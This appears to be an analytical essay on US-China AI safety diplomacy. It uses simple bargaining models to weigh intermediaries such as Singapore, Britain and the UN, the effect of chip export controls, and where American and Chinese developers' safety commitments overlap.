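| Official AI dialogue | First round September 2026, second due 27 November | A plan for an incident channel |
| Armed forces | Washington, 2–3 November; Shanghai, 18–20 November | Topics for further talks on maritime safety, nothing public on AI |
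| Unofficial meetings of experts | About a dozen since 2023 | Shared accounts of the risks |
| Companies | Seoul AI summit, May 2024 | Voluntary commitments by US developers and China's Zhipu |
| Scientists | Singapore, April 2025 | An agreed list of research priorities |
| ISO and IEC | Joint AI committee since 2017 | Published standards, including one for managing AI |
| United Nations | General Assembly decision, August 2025 | A scientific panel on AI and a regular global dialogue |

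The official channels have produced no safety standard so far, and even the incident channel is mostly a plan. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that neither government has said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. The military channels, described in Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), are better established, but they deal with encounters between ships and aircraft.

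The unofficial meetings have gone further on substance. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, one such series, agreed on red lines that no AI system should cross, including copying itself without human approval and helping to build weapons of mass destruction. Scientists can agree on such a list more easily than governments because they don't have to enforce it.

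The direct link between the governments could also close again. A trade dispute could interrupt the AI dialogue because the same people handle both. The trade truce expires in January 2027, and Africanews' *China pushes back against US plans for new tariffs* (2026) relays reports that Washington is preparing new tariffs. The risk of a break raises what an intermediary can expect to gain. In the running example, suppose there is a 30% chance that A and C stop talking. B gets 50 if they stop and 40 if they continue, so its expected gain is 43.

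Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments alongside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but it is now on the Entity List, which makes private meetings with it legally risky for US developers. Meeting through the joint committee of ISO and IEC is safer, and the committee is also one of the few bodies in which the United States and China both help write a text and then vote on it.

### Who could stand in the middle

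| Candidate | Do both sides accept it? | Does it carry messages or shape terms? | Could the two bypass it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Yes, as a host for scientists | Mostly messages, with some influence on research priorities | Easily for governments, less easily for researchers |
| United Kingdom | Both attended its 2023 summit | It can shape test methods and, as G20 president, the agenda | Yes |
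| Network of government AI institutes | The United States helped found it in 2024, without China | It shapes test methods | Yes, and anyone can copy a published method |
| United Nations | China wants it in the central role, but Trump rejects global regulation | It can shape the shared account of the risks | Yes |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | China leads it, and the United States is not a founding member | It can shape terms for its members | The United States already does |

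Britain has the best record of getting both governments to endorse the same text. At its Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, the United States, China, 26 other countries and the EU signed a declaration that AI could cause catastrophic harm, but it required almost nothing of them. Britain is also a close US ally, so China may prefer a different go-between for anything confidential.

Singapore has good relations with both the United States and China and belongs to the network of institutes. But under the US chip rule of November 2026, suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips there. Singapore therefore needs US permission to equip its data centres, which gives it a reason not to offend the United States. The same rule covers Indonesia and Brazil, both founding members of China's new organisation.

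The network of institutes is poorly placed to carry messages to China, since China was not among its founders. It can still influence a common standard by publishing test methods that Chinese laboratories find useful. An institute could do this without China's prior agreement, but it would receive nothing in return.

The two governments disagree most sharply about the UN. Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026) quotes a Chinese spokesman who wants the UN at the centre of AI governance and direct talks with the United States to continue. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI). Yet Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report that Trump said both leaders want regulations.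 The two remarks are compatible if Trump objects only to rules made by an international body. In that case the more realistic goal is two similar sets of national rules, and an intermediary could help by comparing them.

Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that China and 28 other states, including Russia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed the organization's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes the organization as outside the UN system. That fits awkwardly with China's wish for the UN to play a central role, although the UN secretary-general attended the signing.

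For China, this body is more of an outside option than an intermediary. If talks with the United States fail, China can still agree on standards with the other members. Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times (2026) claim that this option is why Washington wanted talks. The timing counts against that claim, because Trump and Xi had already agreed in May to an official dialogue, two months before the signing. The option is worth less for safety than for trade. According to Arab48's *بقيادة صينية* (2026), the founders include 10 African and 12 Asian countries. Few members other than China have companies that build frontier models, so a standard among them would do little to restrain the rivals China worries about most.

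Some countries matter more for what they control than for the messages they can carry. World Journal's *中荷外長會晤 願合作發展AI 加強軍事應用AI多邊治理* reports that the Chinese and Dutch foreign ministers issued a joint statement supporting international cooperation on AI and stronger multilateral governance of its military uses. US restrictions prevent the Dutch company ASML from selling its newest chip-making machines to China. The Netherlands therefore has something China wants but could not offer much of it without American consent.

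### Passing on a method and passing on a promise

An intermediary needs little trust to pass on a test method. If a British institute sends a Chinese laboratory a method for checking whether a model can help with a cyberattack, the laboratory can run the test and judge the method by the results. A promise requires more trust because its value depends on what the side that made it does later, perhaps in secret.

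Suppose that the United States and China each consider holding back a dangerous capability. Each gains 6 if both hold back, but loses 4 if it holds back and the other secretly goes ahead. With a probability p that the other side keeps its word, holding back is worthwhile if

6p − 4(1 − p) > 0,

which means that p must be above 40%. If the United States thinks the probability is 30%, it will not hold back, and it will not change its mind because Singapore reports that China has promised to comply. A government that planned to cheat would send the same promise.

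An intermediary can reduce the incentive to cheat if it can detect cheating. Suppose China would gain 5 units of benefit by cheating but lose 20 in cooperation if caught. A 25% chance of detection is then enough to cancel the advantage. The intermediary could also hold something valuable and release it only to a party that had complied. Besides connecting the two sides, it would therefore need either access to secret facilities or control over something both sides want.

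This gives an intermediary a share even when the two sides can talk. In the running example, a pact between A and C is worth 30 when they have a direct link. But if they cannot trust each other without B's inspectors, a pact without B is worth 0. The joint gains are then the same as when the link is missing, and B gets 50 instead of 40. Small countries that want influence may therefore gain more by training inspectors than by hosting talks, although neither the United States nor China would readily admit foreign inspectors to its most advanced laboratories.

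The understanding on military AI shows how far the two governments are from this. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that AI should not take major military actions autonomously and that humans must always be involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks mentions the agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance or which operations count as major. A better messenger could help them define which operations are major, but could not tell either side whether the other's commanders were following the agreement.

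The incident channel would be easier because it would carry information. A government that warns of a failure in one of its own country's models is admitting an embarrassment, so the other side has a reason to believe it. Silence is harder to interpret, since it may mean nothing happened, nobody noticed or somebody decided not to report. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri also notes that such a mechanism works only after something has gone wrong, and he wants the next talks to cover what developers must do before they release a model. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that the two countries will share best practices for testing advanced models before release.

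### Chip controls and China's disagreement point

The United States can affect how well China does without an agreement by tightening or loosening its controls on chip exports, because Chinese developers want American chips. It loosened them slightly in January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption that the government would refuse exports of Nvidia's H200 chip to China with a case-by-case review.

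In November the United States tightened its export controls on advanced chips again. Chinese companies had been renting these chips in other countries' data centres, which the earlier controls on shipments did not prevent. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives a Chinese-owned company more than a set amount of computing power. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts the limit at roughly 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. Shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil also need licences, with some exemptions for US-owned companies.

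One view is that such controls strengthen the US position in every negotiation with China, including one about safety. The other is that they give China less reason to agree to anything. The Nash solution helps to distinguish these views. The table shows invented numbers for a US-China safety agreement, on the assumption that the two countries can divide the gains freely.

| Situation | US without a deal | China without a deal | Total with a deal | US share | China's share |
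|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No chip controls | 30 | 30 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Controls that a deal would lift | 30 | 10 | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Controls that stay either way | 30 | 10 | 80 | 50 | 30 |
| Controls that stay, and China fears a deal would bring more | 30 | 10 | 55 | 37.5 | 17.5 |

Controls improve the US share only if a deal would lift them. If they stay in force whether or not China signs, China loses 20 either way and has as much to gain from an agreement as before, so the United States gets nothing extra from the safety talks. If China expects to lose another 25 because the information it revealed would help Washington design further controls, both sides end up with less. If that expected loss were 40, there would be nothing left to gain from an agreement.

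The situation in late 2026 looks most like the last two rows. Bessent has said the H200 remains the most advanced chip China can buy, and according to Mint he expects no change in Nvidia export policy. Supporters of the November rule mostly present it as a way to protect security and the American lead, rather than as something to trade for safety commitments. Thorbecke reports that a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster has warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country's technology.

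China's official response has been hostile. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry accused the United States of departing from what the two presidents had agreed and threatened countermeasures. Chinese experts quoted in Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips* say the rule will not stop the country's progress in AI. Asia Times describes a similar consensus in China that more controls will only push its companies towards self-sufficiency. If so, China's payoff without a deal would rise from 10 back towards 30, and the controls would give the United States less leverage.

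These statements are weak evidence, because a party that is short of chips has a strong reason to play down the shortage. Bessent's evidence is also ambiguous. He says that Chinese companies have ordered few H200s because they are trying to develop their own chips, and that they are probably many years behind. The low orders could mean that China needs the H200 less than Washington assumed, or that it will accept a significant loss now to avoid depending on a supplier that may cut it off. Either way, an offer of more H200s would probably win few concessions from China.

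The rule also did not stop the two presidents from agreeing on military AI three days after its release. But that agreement requires neither side to give up much, and China might react differently if asked to accept a demanding standard.

Whether the United States could trade chips for safety depends partly on who controls each subject. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule, and Bessent leads both the Treasury and the American side of the AI dialogue, so he is well placed to link the two subjects. A negotiator could easily adjust the rule's terms by raising the limit on rented computing power or taking a country off the list. The dates would also allow a trade, since public comments on the rule are open until 19 January 2027, the month the trade truce runs out. According to NDTV Profit's *China Threatens Countermeasures After US Shuts Its 'Rent-A-Chip' Loophole*,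 existing data centres have 90 days from the effective date to get a licence, which takes them to mid-February.

Domestic politics may keep Trump from conceding much. Rush Doshi, a China adviser in the Biden White House, attributes the rule to the scandal that led to Jensen Huang briefly losing his job at Nvidia, according to VOA. If Doshi is right, Trump would find it hard to relax the rule soon afterwards without looking weak.

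Some specialists on both sides would rather keep chips out of the safety talks. TAG24 quotes Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, who thinks that separate meetings on chip exports might improve the atmosphere, and Thorbecke argues that neither side should trade chip access for promises about shared risks. In the table, the United States would lose the chance of getting 60 by linking the two subjects, and the outcome with 37.5 would become less likely. Since Washington does not seem to be offering to lift the export controls, it gives up little by keeping the talks separate.

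### Where the developers' commitments already meet

Chinese developers have made some of the same promises as American ones, but in less detail. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a set of voluntary commitments that included testing their models for dangerous behaviour. METR's comparison covers twelve companies with published safety policies, none of them Chinese. Thorbecke cites the research group Concordia AI, which found that only five of China's ten leading developers had reported safety evaluation results with any release over the past year.

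| Element | United States | China | Concession a common rule would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Part of the leading developers' safety policies | Promised in 2024, but half of the leading developers publish no results | Small if each side runs the tests itself |
| Incident warnings | Required by law in California and New York | Agreed in principle with the US government | Small, once they define an incident |
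| Risk thresholds | In every policy that METR first compared | Proposed by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory in 2025 | Moderate, since companies would have to adopt them |
| Outside audits | Promised in the White House accord | Regulators assess public services before launch, mainly for political content | Small with national auditors, large with foreign ones |
| Limits on pace | Companies disagree | A limit could fix China's companies in second place | Largest |

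A common test method seems to require the least from either side, because each country could test its own models and publish only the results, without handing over a model or its training data. Much of the work is already public, and Concordia found that China's monthly output of research on frontier AI safety rose about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026. Tests for biological weapons are the hard cases, because the questions themselves may be dangerous to share.

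Agreement on what to do after a worrying result would be harder. Most leading US developers run their best models on their own servers, so they can monitor users and withdraw a model. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers needed to run a model, so anyone can run the models on their own computers and the developers cannot take them back. Requiring developers to monitor use after release would cost an American company some money but force many Chinese companies to change how they do business. Requiring tests before release would affect the two more equally.

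Chinese companies may have other reasons to accept such a rule that don't depend on trusting Washington. Thorbecke thinks China should demand more of its own industry if it wants to help set global rules. A developer that wants foreign customers would also benefit from showing them results from a test they recognised.

### Does the position in the middle pay?

Under the Myerson value, an intermediary should gain the most extra from the lack of a direct link between the United States and China when the two could have adopted the standard by themselves, and nothing extra when the standard also needs everyone else.

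A common test method is close to the first case. The United States and China could agree on one without any third country, and most of the value would come from their own models. If they could not talk, a go-between could expect a large share of the credit and some say over the content. Now that the governments do talk, a go-between should get much less of both. The record roughly fits this. In 2023, when the two had little direct contact on AI safety, Britain brought both governments into talks and gained a prominent role in the field. In 2026, they agreed on the incident channel and the military understanding with no visible help from a third country.

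This comparison covers only two periods, and nobody has measured what Britain gained. The presidents also had other reasons to meet so often in 2026, especially trade, so intermediaries might have lost their role even if AI had not been on the agenda.

An agreement to limit the computing power used for training is closer to the second case. It would have to include the countries that host large data centres, and probably those that make chips and chip-making equipment, because developers could otherwise move there to avoid the limit. The model predicts an equal share for each indispensable country, but the United States has not treated the countries that host data centres as equals. It imposed its licensing rule on Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. A country that objects can lose its supply of advanced chips, and its right to refuse is worth little if using it would mean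 losing its data centres.
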